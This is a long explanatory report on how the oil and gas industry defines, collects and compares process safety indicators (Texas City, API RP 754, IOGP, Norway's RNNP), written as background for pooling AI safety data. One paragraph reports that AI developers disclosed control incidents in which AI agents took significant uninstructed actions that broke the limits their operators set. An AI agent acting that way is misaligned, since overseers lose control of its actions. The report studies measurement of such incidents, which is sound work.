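# Collecting and comparing safety indicators across AI developers

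## What safety indicators are and why industries pool them

A safety indicator is a number, calculated by a fixed rule, used to judge how well a company is managing a hazard. Examples include the injury rate at a factory, the number of gas leaks at a refinery, and the share of a refinery's alarms that fail when tested. Oil, gas and chemical companies track many such numbers internally and send some of them to a trade association or government body, which combines them and publishes rates for the industry, sometimes company by company. People have only recently begun asking whether AI developers could do the same, and the oil industry has had more time to learn what goes wrong when companies pool indicators.

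One reason to pool safety data is that major accidents are so rare at any one site that going without them proves little. Suppose one refinery has a major explosion once every fifty years on average, and another has one every ten years. If explosions occur at random, the safer refinery has about an 82% chance (e^−0.2) of getting through a decade without one, and the more dangerous refinery has about a 37% chance (e^−1). A decade without an explosion is therefore only about 2.2 times as likely at the safer refinery. Across a hundred refineries, the expected number of explosions in a decade is 20 if all are the safer kind and 100 if all are the more dangerous kind, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

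A fatality rate is informative for a whole industry and perhaps for a very large company, but not for a single site that can go for years without a death. The sociologist Hopkins (2007), in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators*, calls this a zoom effect. Managers at such a site have to count more frequent events, which only works if those events are related to the rare ones. BP's refinery at Texas City is the standard example of choosing the wrong thing to count.

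### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at the BP Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, reconstructs what happened. The operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours while none flowed out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. When the tower overflowed, relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum of 1950s design whose stack vented straight into the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapor. Fifteen contractors working in and around nearby trailers died, and another 180 people were hurt.

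BP had been tracking recordable injuries at the site per 100 full-time workers per year, and lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work for a day or more. BP's recordable rate counted a death the same as an injury. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP chief executive that their recordable injury rate was the lowest ever. But from 2002 to 2004, the number of times material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year.

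Both figures can be right because they concern different hazards. Most workplace injuries come from hazards such as falls, trips and vehicles, which Hopkins groups under personal safety. Process safety concerns the escape of flammable or toxic material, which hurts people far less often but can kill many at once. The low injury rate at Texas City was decent evidence that workers seldom fell off ladders, but it had almost no bearing on whether a tower would overflow.

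The injury rate was harmful as well as uninformative, because BP based decisions on it. The CSB found that in 2003–2004 it was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme, where safety made up 10% of the bonus and cost categories 50%. The refinery also tracked the share of process safety repairs and recommendations it completed on time, but managers removed that measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and completion fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. BP's refining executives considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, also focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

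### Barriers, near misses, and leading and lagging indicators

Better indicators start with barriers, the safeguards that prevent an accident or limit its effects. At Texas City, the level indicator, the alarm, the relief valves and the drum were all barriers, of varying quality. API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021) uses the psychologist James Reason's picture of barriers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A later version of the picture shows the slices as spinning disks, because the holes change size and move.

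This picture shows why it is worth recording a near miss, an event that caused no serious harm but created a real risk of it. A near miss reveals that some of the slices have holes. Texas City had many near misses. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had gone above the range of the level instrument, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. The CSB found that operators had not reported these episodes and managers had not looked them up in the computer records. There had also been eight earlier releases from the same unit's drum and stack. BP investigated two of them as safety incidents, and three appeared in none of its databases. Safety specialists use the term "precursor events" for events like these, which could have grown into a major accident but did not.

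A lagging indicator counts harmful or dangerous events that have already happened. A leading indicator measures the condition of the safeguards before anything happens, for instance the share that fail when tested. The two can be hard to tell apart. Hopkins compares three numbers for the same alarms: the share that technicians tested on schedule, the share that failed the test, and the number that failed in real use. He shows that British regulators' guidance on process safety indicators classifies the second sometimes as leading and sometimes as lagging. More importantly, the first two can move independently. A refinery may test every alarm on time and find half of them broken, or fall behind on testing while every alarm works, so a scheme that collects only the punctuality of tests can't establish whether the alarms work.

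Hopkins also makes a useful criticism of the inquiry that BP itself commissioned, whose panel wrote that BP had relied too much on lagging indicators. He argues that the problem with an injury rate is that it measures the wrong hazard, and that the 607 escapes of material, also a lagging indicator, would have been an excellent warning. I find this persuasive for Texas City, but it depends on the events being frequent. Where they are rare, a single company has to rely mostly on tests of its safeguards.

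### From one refinery to a shared standard

That inquiry was the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker. It concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable at its US refineries, and that other companies measured process safety in the same way. The panel also warned that people can become complacent after a period without accidents.

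In March 2007, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main US trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard together. The standard would contain leading and lagging indicators, some for nationwide public reporting and some for use at individual plants. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that the CSB addressed the whole industry because refining and petrochemicals had no standardised process safety indicators. Managers therefore had no industry figure to compare with a count such as 607 escapes a year.

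The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) had already begun work on common definitions. According to its guide *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), it set up a committee in 2006 and published the definitions in December 2007. These became the basis of the new standard, API Recommended Practice 754 (API RP 754), which API published in April 2010. By then the union had withdrawn from the drafting committee. The CSB accepted the standard only in 2022, as an "acceptable alternative action", and noted that the committee had included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders.

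### The four tiers

API RP 754 sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count process safety events (unplanned releases of material from industrial equipment), classed by severity. Tiers 3 and 4 cover the safeguards and how they are managed.

| Tier | What it covers | Refinery example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious releases | Ten barrels of gasoline leak from a pipe within an hour | Public reporting and comparison between companies |
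| 2 | Lesser releases | Two barrels of gasoline leak from a pipe within an hour | Public reporting and comparison between companies |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens during an upset and vents gas harmlessly, as designed | Inside one company or plant |
| 4 | Management performance | The share of inspections of safety-critical equipment completed on schedule | Inside one company or plant |

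A gasoline release counts as Tier 2 if it reaches 100 kg in any one hour, and as Tier 1 if it reaches 1,000 kg. The limits vary by material, and the lowest Tier 1 limit is 5 kg, for the most poisonous gases. A release of any size also counts as Tier 1 if it puts an employee off work, causes a fire that costs the company $100,000 or more, or leads officials to declare an evacuation.

The rule is deliberately mechanical, so that people at different refineries will classify the same spill the same way. This gives some odd results. In one CCPS example, the same ten barrels of gasoline seep into the soil over two weeks, or about 0.03 barrels an hour. At that rate the spill belongs in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, even though the soil receives ten barrels either way. A company may still record it in Tier 3.

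Tiers 3 and 4 lack that property. In testimony to the CSB, API (2012) argued that plants differ too much in their processes, and therefore in their barriers, for one definition to fit them all. A plant with forty automatic shutdown systems will probably log more demands on them than a plant with ten, yet it may be safer. API RP 754 requires companies to keep indicators at all four tiers but lets them choose their own for Tiers 3 and 4.

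The trade magazine ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators* reports two objections from the CSB's board. The board said that the standard relied on lagging measures too infrequent to drive improvement, and that its public reporting rules would not let outsiders judge individual sites. I doubt that API could have satisfied the board completely, because the events that companies can define identically tend to be rarer and more conspicuous, while the frequent signals depend on how each plant is built.

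To compare a large company with a small one, the collector must divide the count by an exposure measure, the amount of activity behind it. API RP 754 uses hours worked:

rate = (number of events ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working for a year. A refinery with three Tier 1 events and 3 million hours worked has a rate of 0.2. A smaller one with two events and 1 million hours has a rate of 0.4, twice as high despite fewer events. Events also get a severity score, because in the rate a modest leak and a fatal explosion each count as one event. An event gets 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, such as harm to people and cost of damage, so an explosion that kills several workers scores at least 27. These weights were optional until the 2021 edition of the standard made them compulsory.

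### Three reasons to pool, and why they conflict

People who call for shared safety data usually want it for one of three purposes, and a scheme that serves one well can serve the others poorly.

Sometimes the aim of pooling is to learn from events. In July 1994, workers at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales overfilled a distillation tower, which released hydrocarbons into the air. The CSB lists the episode in its timeline for Texas City, where the same kind of failure killed fifteen people eleven years later. A table would show Milford Haven as a single event, but another refinery could have used an account of how the tower came to overflow and which instruments misled the operators. This kind of learning needs detail and candour. It does not require an exposure measure or a record of every event, and the company's name adds little.

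Staff can easily stop being candid about incidents. Texas City's own safety plan for 2005 listed as a risk that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. CCPS notes that when a company starts a near-miss programme, a rise in reports is at first a good sign. Ranking companies by near misses would therefore be close to worthless, because the company that reports the most might simply be the most honest.

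Comparing companies, or benchmarking, has the opposite requirements: narrow definitions, a fair exposure measure, and high completeness, which is the share of actual events that get reported. If one company reports nine events in ten and another reports half, their ranking mostly reflects how much they report. Benchmarks do influence managers' decisions. BP compared its Texas City refinery with rivals using data from Solomon Associates, a consultancy that measured costs, staffing and equipment availability but not process safety. The data showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than its peers, and in 2004, when the plant was in visibly poor repair, its managers adopted a goal of closing the 25% gap. A shared safety figure might have discouraged them from seeking that cut.

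A regulator or an insurer may only want to know whether the industry as a whole is getting safer. Totals are enough for that, so the collector can remove names and even tolerate gaps, provided that the definitions, the membership and the degree of under-reporting stay roughly constant from year to year. According to API, a statistically valid indicator needs a consistent definition, a fairly consistent pool of reporters, a minimum amount of data and a measure to divide by. However, totals hide individual bad sites. The Baker Panel found that as safety data moved up through BP, staff combined the refineries' figures until no single refinery's results were visible, and the same can happen with an industry average.

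In AI, the relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, most clearly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A looser definition adds Meta and several Chinese laboratories, but the total is still well below the thirty-two companies that, according to API, submitted US refining data for 2011. Disasters at so few companies would be too rare to yield a rate, but smaller events are already happening. During 2026, several of these developers disclosed control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Each developer chose what to disclose. Without a common rule for counting incidents or a common measure of activity to divide by, outsiders can't tell whether a longer list means more incidents or more openness, which is why shared counts are now being proposed.

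## How oil and gas trade associations collect and publish event rates

API's published totals of Tier 1 and Tier 2 releases at US refineries begin with 2011, the first full year after it issued API RP 754. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), whose members drill for and produce oil and gas around the world, keeps a similar count using definitions from the same standard. Both schemes are voluntary, and companies classify their own events.

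### From a leaking pipe to a published rate

API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) includes a sample event description in which a pipe that returns liquid to a distillation tower leaks because water dripping from another pipe has corroded it from the outside. Suppose 1,300 kg of a liquid as flammable as gasoline escapes outdoors within an hour, and nobody is hurt.

The company's staff first check that the event belongs in the count. API excludes office fires, incidents with trucks on the road, falls unrelated to a release, and routine emissions within a permit. The staff then look up the liquid in a table of eight hazard categories. Its outdoor threshold for Tier 1 is 1,000 kg in any one hour, so this leak is a Tier 1 event. A leak of 400 kg would have been Tier 2. The Tier 1 threshold drops to 100 kg indoors, because people there are closer to the release and have fewer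 ways out.

A small leak can still count because of its consequences, and the threshold for Tier 2 is lower than for Tier 1. An injury that needs more than first aid is enough for Tier 2, as is a fire that does $2,500 of damage, compared with $100,000 for Tier 1. Those amounts come from the third edition of the standard, which applied to data up to 2025. API (2026) published a fourth edition in August that adjusts them for inflation.

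The criteria are stricter for releases through a relief valve. These count only if the amount exceeds the limit and at least one of four things also happens: liquid rains down, the discharge reaches a place where it could endanger people, people on site have to shelter or leave, or officials act, for example by closing a road.

Each spring, API asks companies to report the previous year's events. According to API (2024), the companies fill in a spreadsheet that API shares with another trade association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), so a company in both surveys reports once. For each refinery, the company enters its location, its capacity, and the hours that employees and contractors worked. For each event, it enters the date and time, what happened and why, the process unit, the material, the equipment that leaked, the consequences, and up to three causes from a standard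 list. It also records what the plant was doing at the time, such as starting up or running steadily. For the corroded pipe, the cause might be "No Inspection", one of the options under equipment inspection.

The company makes all of these judgements itself. It may use either of two systems for classifying materials, which occasionally produce different results, but it must keep to the one it chooses. To keep classifications consistent, API supplies about 100 worked examples, most of which began as questions from users. It also used the earliest submissions to find definitions that needed clarifying. These steps help an honest company put a leak in the right tier, but they would not reveal a leak that a company left out.

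AFPM publishes its own totals under the same standard, and comparing them with API's gives a rough idea of how much the rate depends on which refineries report. For 2011, API's table lists 165 Tier 1 events at 75 refineries, a rate of 0.1232. AFPM counted 225 events at 105 refineries, a rate of 0.1553, which is 26% higher. From 2019 to 2022, when nearly the same refineries reported to both associations, their Tier 1 counts were identical.

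The spreadsheet has no place for Tier 3 or Tier 4 figures because API holds that plants differ too much for one definition to fit them all. Kelly Keim, an ExxonMobil Chemical engineer and vice-chair of the committee that drafted the standard, gave another reason at a CSB hearing in Houston in July 2012. Keim said the committee had found almost nobody who had tried to turn such counts into comparable rates, and had not wanted to delay the standard (hearing transcript, CSB 2012).

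A CSB investigator objected that some companies already compared leading indicators across their own sites. Keim replied that such comparisons are easier when the plants are more alike. The obstacle he described is therefore the variety of plants in the industry, and it would be smaller in an industry where companies ran similar equipment.

### What the rate measures

The table combines API's figures for 2020–2024 with the 2025 figures that API has since added. Rates are per 200,000 hours worked.

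| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 29 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 27 | 26 |
| Refineries | 101 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| Share of US refining capacity | 93% | 94% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Tier 1 events | 85 | 96 | 92 | 85 | 90 | 77 |
| Tier 1 rate | 0.0612 | 0.0770 | 0.0682 | 0.0604 | 0.0654 | 0.0574 |
| Tier 2 events | 182 | 219 | 233 | 211 | 234 | 182 |
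| Tier 2 rate | 0.1311 | 0.1756 | 0.1728 | 0.1500 | 0.1699 | 0.1356 |

API's table omits the hours worked, but readers can calculate them from the event count and the rate. For 2024, they come to 90 × 200,000 ÷ 0.0654, or about 275 million. That is a year's work for roughly 138,000 people, or nearly 1,500 per refinery. At the 2024 rate, a refinery with 1,000 workers would have a Tier 1 event about once every eighteen months.

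The hours include contractors' work but exclude major construction projects, whose hours would increase the total and make the rate look better. API chose hours because companies already record them, they have some relevance to harm, and they suit many kinds of plant. It judged that alternatives, such as the volume of material a plant processes, did not combine these advantages as well.

Hours worked measure how many people are present, which is only loosely related to how much can leak. According to AFPM's figures, refinery hours fell by a quarter during the pandemic, from 335 million in 2019 to 250 million in 2021. Tier 1 events fell only from 102 to 96, so the rate per hour worked rose by 26%. The rate can't show whether refineries became more dangerous for the amount of work they did or whether fewer people were tending much the same equipment.

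API advises readers not to make much of a change from one year to the next, and highlights a five-year rolling average instead. Its reasons are that there are few refineries, the events are statistically rare, and they come in whole numbers. If events occur at random and the expected number is 90, the actual count will typically differ from that by about 9 or 10 (the square root of 90), which is around 10%. The count fell by 13 between 2024 and 2025, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size between two such years.

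The average for 2021–2025 is 0.0655. It is based on 440 events, and the same calculation gives a typical error of about 5%. Averaging over five years makes the rate steadier but slower to show change. If the true rate rose by half in a single year, the five-year average would rise by only about a tenth, which readers could easily mistake for noise.

### The plan to publish company results

At the 2012 hearing, API also described how it expected to release the data in stages (Keim 2012, *ANSI / API RP 754*). It would use the 2010 and 2011 figures to introduce the scheme and validate the data. For 2012 it would publish an industry total, for 2013 blinded results (company-level figures without the companies' names), and for 2014 "company transparent results", which in that sequence can only mean results with the names attached. Tier 2 might follow a year behind Tier 1.

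API's written testimony is more guarded than the list and makes no binding commitment. API wrote that industry totals for 2012 "may be published", that it "expects to publish" blinded results for 2013, and that publication of transparent results "is expected" for 2014. When a CSB investigator asked Keim for just the total number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events so far, he declined, saying that API would publish once it was confident that companies were applying the standard properly.

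API's public table now runs to 2025 and still gives only industry totals. Participating companies also receive a fuller industry report and a private one comparing their own figures with everyone else's. A refining executive can therefore see whether the company is doing worse than average, but its workers, neighbours and investors can't learn this from API. They depend on what the company publishes itself, because the standard allows companies to publish their own figures instead of reporting through a trade association.

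Company figures warrant caution because they are based on few events. AFPM advises drawing conclusions about individual companies from a longer period, so that one unusual year matters less. API now has fifteen years of data. Over the past five, the average participating company had about 16 Tier 1 events and 40 Tier 2 events. Those numbers are too small to rank companies precisely, and many companies fall below the average, but five-year figures for the larger refiners would be steady enough to show a big difference.

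Another reason for withholding names is that companies might otherwise stop taking part. An early draft of the standard warned that transparency at national level could amount to "name & shame" and discourage participation, according to Nibarger (2012), reporting on behalf of the United Steelworkers in *CSB Meeting Leading and Lagging Indicator Metrics*. This is a serious concern in a voluntary scheme, and API's coverage of about 94% of refining capacity would be hard to replace.

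### What the CSB and the unions objected to

In 2012 the CSB voted two to one that API was moving in the right direction, though it had wanted API to do more. CSB's *Board Concludes American Petroleum Institute Has Made “Acceptable” Progress on Recommendation* (2012) describes the recommendation's aim as letting regulators, workers and nearby communities compare a site with similar ones and with the national average.

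CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* credits the standard with counting contractors, who can make up half the workforce and often work during risky periods such as start-ups. It also lists nine shortcomings, including too little protection for employees who report near misses and a drafting committee with no statisticians. The board also complained that serious releases are too infrequent to be useful. In support, Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, cited a consultant's estimate that at many sites the yearly number would have to at least double before anyone could reliably detect a change.

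The unions had left the committee in August 2009 in protest at its balance of votes. Keim's list of members has eleven refining companies and three unions. Nibarger argued that the majority had used its votes to keep important events out of the public count, and gave examples:

- A pump motor caught fire and shut down a whole unit. A new motor alone cost more than $200,000, but no hydrocarbons had escaped, so the fire did not count.
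- A pipe leaked 773 pounds of butane and similar material over 24 hours, too slowly to reach the hourly limit.
- In April and May 2010, BP's Texas City refinery sent 513,793 pounds of hydrocarbons (about 233 tonnes) to its flare over 40 days. The flare burned them without any of the four consequences that would have made the release count.

The flaring case shows the main disagreement. The union sees a relief system as the last defence before a catastrophe. If it operates, several other barriers have probably failed already, so the union argued that leaving such events out of the count loses a warning. Keim answered that Tiers 1 and 2 should contain events with some sign of harm, and that companies still record and investigate the others in Tier 3. He also argued that comparing plants would be misleading, because no available measure could adjust for how many relief devices a plant has and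 how stable its processes are.

Keim's argument is a good reason not to rank plants by how often their relief valves open. It is a weaker reason not to publish a national total, which would not rank plants and could still show whether such events were becoming more common. At the hearing, Mark Griffon, the board member who had voted against API, made the related point that other refineries would want to learn from cases in which the last barrier had almost failed.

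Keim said that API had turned nobody away from the committee and had kept everything agreed before the unions left. The unions had obtained one lasting concession: every site must report its figures for all four tiers to its own employees each year. Each site must also make a summary of its Tier 1 and Tier 2 events available locally, though it decides how.

### IOGP's worldwide count

IOGP applies the Tier 1 and Tier 2 definitions to drilling and production, on land and at sea. Its members don't have to submit data. For 2024, 48 companies reported 188 Tier 1 and 725 Tier 2 events, at rates of 0.08 and 0.29 per million hours worked (IOGP, 2025). Multiplying API's rates by five puts them on the same scale and gives refineries a 2024 Tier 1 rate of 0.33. The difference is weak evidence about who is more careful, since drilling and refinery crews work near quite different equipment.

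In *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, IOGP's safety director, Tom Frost (2026), reports the same number of Tier 1 events in 2025 as in 2024, while the hours in IOGP's overall safety data fell by 7%. If drilling and production hours also fell by 7%, the Tier 1 rate rose to about 0.09.

IOGP describes more checking than API does. Its database tests entries automatically, and companies fill in a questionnaire about how well their data match the definitions. The secretariat and a group of specialists then review each submission. The specialists see a code instead of the company's name, and only the secretariat contacts the company. If a figure looks wrong and the company can't confirm it, the secretariat may leave the figure out.

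Companies also report which barriers failed in each Tier 1 event and choose its causes from a standard list. In 2021 they most often chose inadequate maintenance, inspection or testing (50 times), followed by inadequate design or management of changes (33 times). They chose poor leadership or organisational culture once. Companies investigate their own events, so they have an obvious reason to blame equipment instead of culture, though culture may also have rarely been a cause.

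IOGP also publishes written accounts of many events, with the causes and what the company did afterwards. Companies submit these separately and do not supply one for every Tier 1 event, so readers can't match the accounts to the totals. JPT's *Analysis of Process Safety Data Aims To Keep People Alive* describes how process safety engineers have reviewed the data each year since 2014, coding the accounts by where the release began and what went wrong. Across several years, they found that fatal releases tended to have different causes from releases that harmed the environment, a pattern that a single company would have too few cases to see.

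IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) warns that its data come from voluntary submissions and are "not necessarily representative" of the whole industry. The 188 Tier 1 events counted for 2024 exclude three others that killed people, because the companies involved did not take part in the process safety survey. IOGP knew about these three only because the companies had reported them to its general safety survey.

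The rates also depend on which companies report their hours. Between 2023 and 2024, reported Tier 2 events rose from 620 to 725, but the published rate fell from 0.31 to 0.29. Hours grew by 15%, and IOGP excluded 87 of the 2024 events from the rate because it lacked the matching hours.

### What has changed since companies began reporting

The clearest achievement is that refiners, chemical companies and oil producers in many countries now use the same two-tier definition of an event. The industry had no common definition before API RP 754.

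API and AFPM also review the pooled data together and have set up groups on equipment condition and human performance. They produce guidance and webinars on recurring problems, including overfilled tanks and the risks of starting up a unit, which operators were doing when the 2005 Texas City explosion occurred. It is harder to establish whether plants changed their practices as a result.

API calculates that its rolling average event rates fell by 33% for Tier 1 and 34% for Tier 2 between 2012 and 2025. Part of the Tier 1 decline may come from a rule change, because the fire damage needed for Tier 1 rose from $25,000 in the first edition to $100,000 in the third. But that change would only have moved fires into Tier 2, and the rate for the two tiers combined also fell by about a third. The decline does not seem to come from refineries joining API's survey either, because AFPM covered at least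 92% of capacity throughout and its five-year Tier 1 average fell by 41% between 2015 and 2022.

US refineries probably have fewer serious releases than they used to, at least per hour worked. It is much less clear whether counting and publishing releases helped. The standard count began with the scheme, so nobody can check whether releases were already declining, and nearly every large refiner takes part, which leaves no good comparison group. The improvement has also stalled. API's five-year Tier 1 average was lowest in 2020, at 0.0606, and has been higher since, although companies still report and compare themselves in the same way.

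Fewer releases also don't necessarily mean fewer disasters. A falling Tier 1 rate doesn't show whether that rate predicts accidents, and CSB staff wanted the standard's next revision to include tests of which indicators do.

In IOGP's 2025 results, the injury rate fell by 6% from 2024, while the fatal accident rate rose by 75%. HSE Review's *Explosion fire or burns leading cause of oil gas fatalities* reports 32 deaths for 2024, and the total rose to 52 in 2025. Deaths from process safety events fell, but the number of Tier 1 events did not. Frost found that 85% of the fatal incidents involved a breach of at least one of the nine Life-Saving Rules that IOGP published in 2018, and that the share has been between 75% and 93% every year since. He concludes that companies already know which controls work but apply them inconsistently.

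## How Norway combines near misses, safeguard tests and a worker survey

API and IOGP concentrate on releases that have already happened. Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), also collects safeguard test results, maintenance backlogs and workers' views of safety. It publishes these alongside its yearly incident counts in a study called RNNP, from the Norwegian for "risk level in Norwegian petroleum activities". Unlike a trade association, Havtil can compare what companies submit with its own incident records.

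### A dispute about whether risk was rising

Major accidents in Norway's offshore industry killed more than 170 people between 1970 and 1985, 123 of them in the Alexander Kielland accident of 1980. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes how unions and officials came to believe in the late 1990s that risk was rising again and that safety was as bad as in the 1970s. Company managers answered that safety had never been better. Neither side could prove its case because the industry mostly tracked injuries that kept people off work, which are a poor guide to the risk of major accidents.

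The regulator started RNNP in 1999 under the Safety Forum, where unions, employers' associations and the authorities meet. The pilot report appeared in April 2001 and covered 1996 to 2000. The Safety Forum still owns the reports and approves each one, as well as every change of method. An advisory group from the same three parties helps choose what to add, and specialists from companies and universities help check the data. By contrast, the unions on API's committee were heavily outnumbered and walked out.

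According to Vinnem, the parties quickly accepted the pilot report's figures as objective, which ended the dispute. He developed the method and edited the reports for their first decade, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, a union or an employer will find it harder to dismiss a bad result after approving the rules that produced it. This effect may not last, since Vinnem also writes that trust between the parties has gradually declined.

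### Where the data come from

RNNP covers about twenty types of hazardous event. Ten of them are precursors to major accidents on installations, including gas leaks, loss of control of a well, fires, ships on a collision course and structural damage. Data on leaks and approaching ships comes mainly from oil companies and rig owners, while data on well incidents, collisions with supply vessels and pipeline damage comes mainly from the regulator's own databases. Companies are required to submit some of the data, and they provide the rest voluntarily.

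Each type has a reporting threshold. Havtil's *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 norsk sokkel*, the published account of the method, explains that the thresholds should capture enough events for analysis without filling the data with trivial ones. A leak counts if it exceeds 0.1 kg per second. A passing ship counts if it is heading into an installation's safety zone and nobody has made contact with it by 25 minutes before a possible impact. It also counts if a standby vessel sets out to meet it. Slow fishing boats and pleasure craft don't count.

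The regulator checks the submissions against its incident register and other databases. Havtil (2026) recorded 208 injuries offshore in 2025, but 60% of them were missing from the official injury forms, and the regulator learned of them only while checking the data. The missing injuries included 12 of the year's 23 serious ones. Vinnem's view that serious injuries are unlikely to go unreported may hold for the final count, but it doesn't hold for the forms alone.

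The check can only find events that left evidence elsewhere, and companies still supply most of the information on safeguards and maintenance. For example, Havtil notes that companies report a smaller backlog of repairs to surfaces, fire protection and insulation than its audits of some operators indicate.

### Turning unlike events into one number

Like API's severity scores, RNNP's main indicator for major accidents gives more weight to worse events. Each event's weight is the average number of deaths expected from it. That average includes the likely case in which the event doesn't escalate, so the weight is usually a small fraction of one death.

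The calculation has four steps. Analysts count the year's precursor events of each type, multiply each count by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the hours that people worked offshore:

R = 10⁸ × Σ(n × w) / H

Here n is the number of events of one type, w is the weight for that type, and H is hours worked. Multiplying by 10⁸ gives expected deaths per 100 million hours, the usual unit for fatal accident rates.

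In a hypothetical year with 50 million hours worked, ten small leaks at w = 0.002 contribute 0.02 expected deaths and one serious well event at w = 0.05 contributes 0.05, for a total of 0.07. Dividing by 50 million and multiplying by 100 million gives R = 0.14. The well event accounts for 71% of the total.

The regulator also publishes a three-year average because one event can dominate a year. It presents the indicator on a relative scale, with 2005 set at 100, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

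The method report lists the actual weights. These are some of those for a fixed production platform:

| Event | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Passing ship on a collision course, in an area monitored by radar | 0.0012 |
| Well incident in the lowest class | 0.0015 |
| Leak of 0.55 kg of oil or gas per second | 0.0022 |
| Well incident in the middle class | 0.0075 |
| Major structural damage | 0.016 |
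| Fire that does not involve oil or gas from the wells | 0.02 |
| Supply vessel hits the platform at nearly full speed without trying to turn away | 0.36 |
| Serious inflow of shallow gas during drilling | 0.56 |

One serious inflow of shallow gas therefore counts as much as about 250 of the leaks in the table.

The trend can also depend on H, the measure of activity used to calculate the rate. On mobile rigs, incidents while lifting equipment in the drilling area rose from 37 in 2024 to 50 in 2025. The rate per million hours of drilling work rose from 6.56 to 8.10, but the rate per well drilled fell from 0.29 to 0.24 because the rigs drilled 63% more wells with 9% more hours. Both rates are valid, though the hourly rate might matter more to a worker and the rate per well to a company planning a fixed number of wells.

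The weighted indicator excludes helicopter incidents, even though helicopters account for a large share of offshore workers' risk. Helicopter operators classify severity differently, so a group that includes pilots, technicians and safety staff reviews the most serious incidents and judges how many barriers remained between each one and a fatal accident. The main helicopter indicator counts incidents with one barrier left or none. No such incidents occurred in 2025.

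### Who sets the weights

The weights are the weakest part of the method, because they have to come from models and expert judgement and nobody can check them against actual deaths. Havtil names only one person killed between 2005 and 2025 by an event of the types in the indicator, a worker on the rig COSL Innovator who died in 2015 when a wave broke the windows of the living quarters.

Most of the weights derive from 23 risk analyses of individual installations, dated 2010 to 2019. For example, the regulator's drilling specialists estimated that a well incident in the lowest class has a 0.2% chance of becoming a blowout. The risk analyses suggest about 0.75 deaths per blowout on a fixed platform. Multiplying the two gives a weight of 0.0015 for such an incident.

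The analyses' estimates of expected deaths from a collision with a supply vessel or similar ship range from 0.001 on one mobile rig to 24.9 on one fixed platform. Some of this variation reflects real differences between installations, but Havtil concluded that some analyses were too pessimistic. One steel installation was supposed to withstand an impact of 14 megajoules, but a detailed calculation showed it could withstand 60.

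The regulator therefore chose 0.36 deaths for the worst kind of collision and set the weights for milder ones at 50% and 5% of that. It describes 0.36 as the median of the analyses, though the 18 values it lists have a median of about 0.67 and a mean of about 3.7. It generally used means for leaks and blowouts, and doing the same for collisions would have made each one count about ten times as much.

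Most of the risk analyses were not useful for weighting structural damage, so specialists estimated the weights from accidents around the world. They later added a "supermajor" class, which has no fixed criteria and counts about twenty times as much as ordinary major damage.

These choices can reverse a trend. Suppose the year after the invented one above has twenty small leaks, no well event and the same hours. R falls from 0.14 to 0.08, although leaks have doubled. If the well event's weight had been 0.01 instead of 0.05, R would have risen from 0.06 to 0.08.

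Analysts weight the most serious events one by one, so the events with the greatest influence on the total also leave the most room for judgement. The one such event in 2025 happened during a cutting operation on a drilling rig, when water mixed with gas gushed up through the drill floor and gas spread to several parts of the rig. In a press release, Havtil names the rig in the year's serious well incident as the Deepsea Bollsta and says that the incident could have become a major accident. When the analysts set the weight, they considered that the spill was limited and that it happened on a mobile rig. The total indicator fell slightly that year, a result that depends partly on the weight they chose.

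Two features make manipulation less likely. The regulator publishes the standard weights, so critics can recalculate the trend using different weights. Each weight also applies to a whole class of installations, so a company gains little by making its own risk analysis more optimistic. It would gain more if the indicator were used to rank companies.

When the regulator revised the weights in 2020, it applied the new ones to every year back to 2000. This prevents an artificial jump in the trend, but the indicator can't show whether platforms have become better at surviving a leak of a given size, because identical leaks in 2003 and 2025 get the same weight.

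Weighting also requires installations that are reasonably alike. The regulator has never developed weights for Norway's onshore plants because they differ too much in type and in the harm they could cause. For these plants, it publishes only event counts and test results.

### Safeguard tests, maintenance and the survey

Since 2002, RNNP has also collected the results of routine tests on safeguards. For each kind of valve or detector, a company reports how many tests it ran and how many failed. The table shows the 2025 results for five safeguards on production installations, with the failure share averaged across installations.

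| Safeguard | Installations | Average tests at each | Average share failing | Industry norm | Installations above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 1% | 3 |
| Gas detectors | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 1% | 10 |
| Deluge valves, which release water onto a fire | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1% | 12 |
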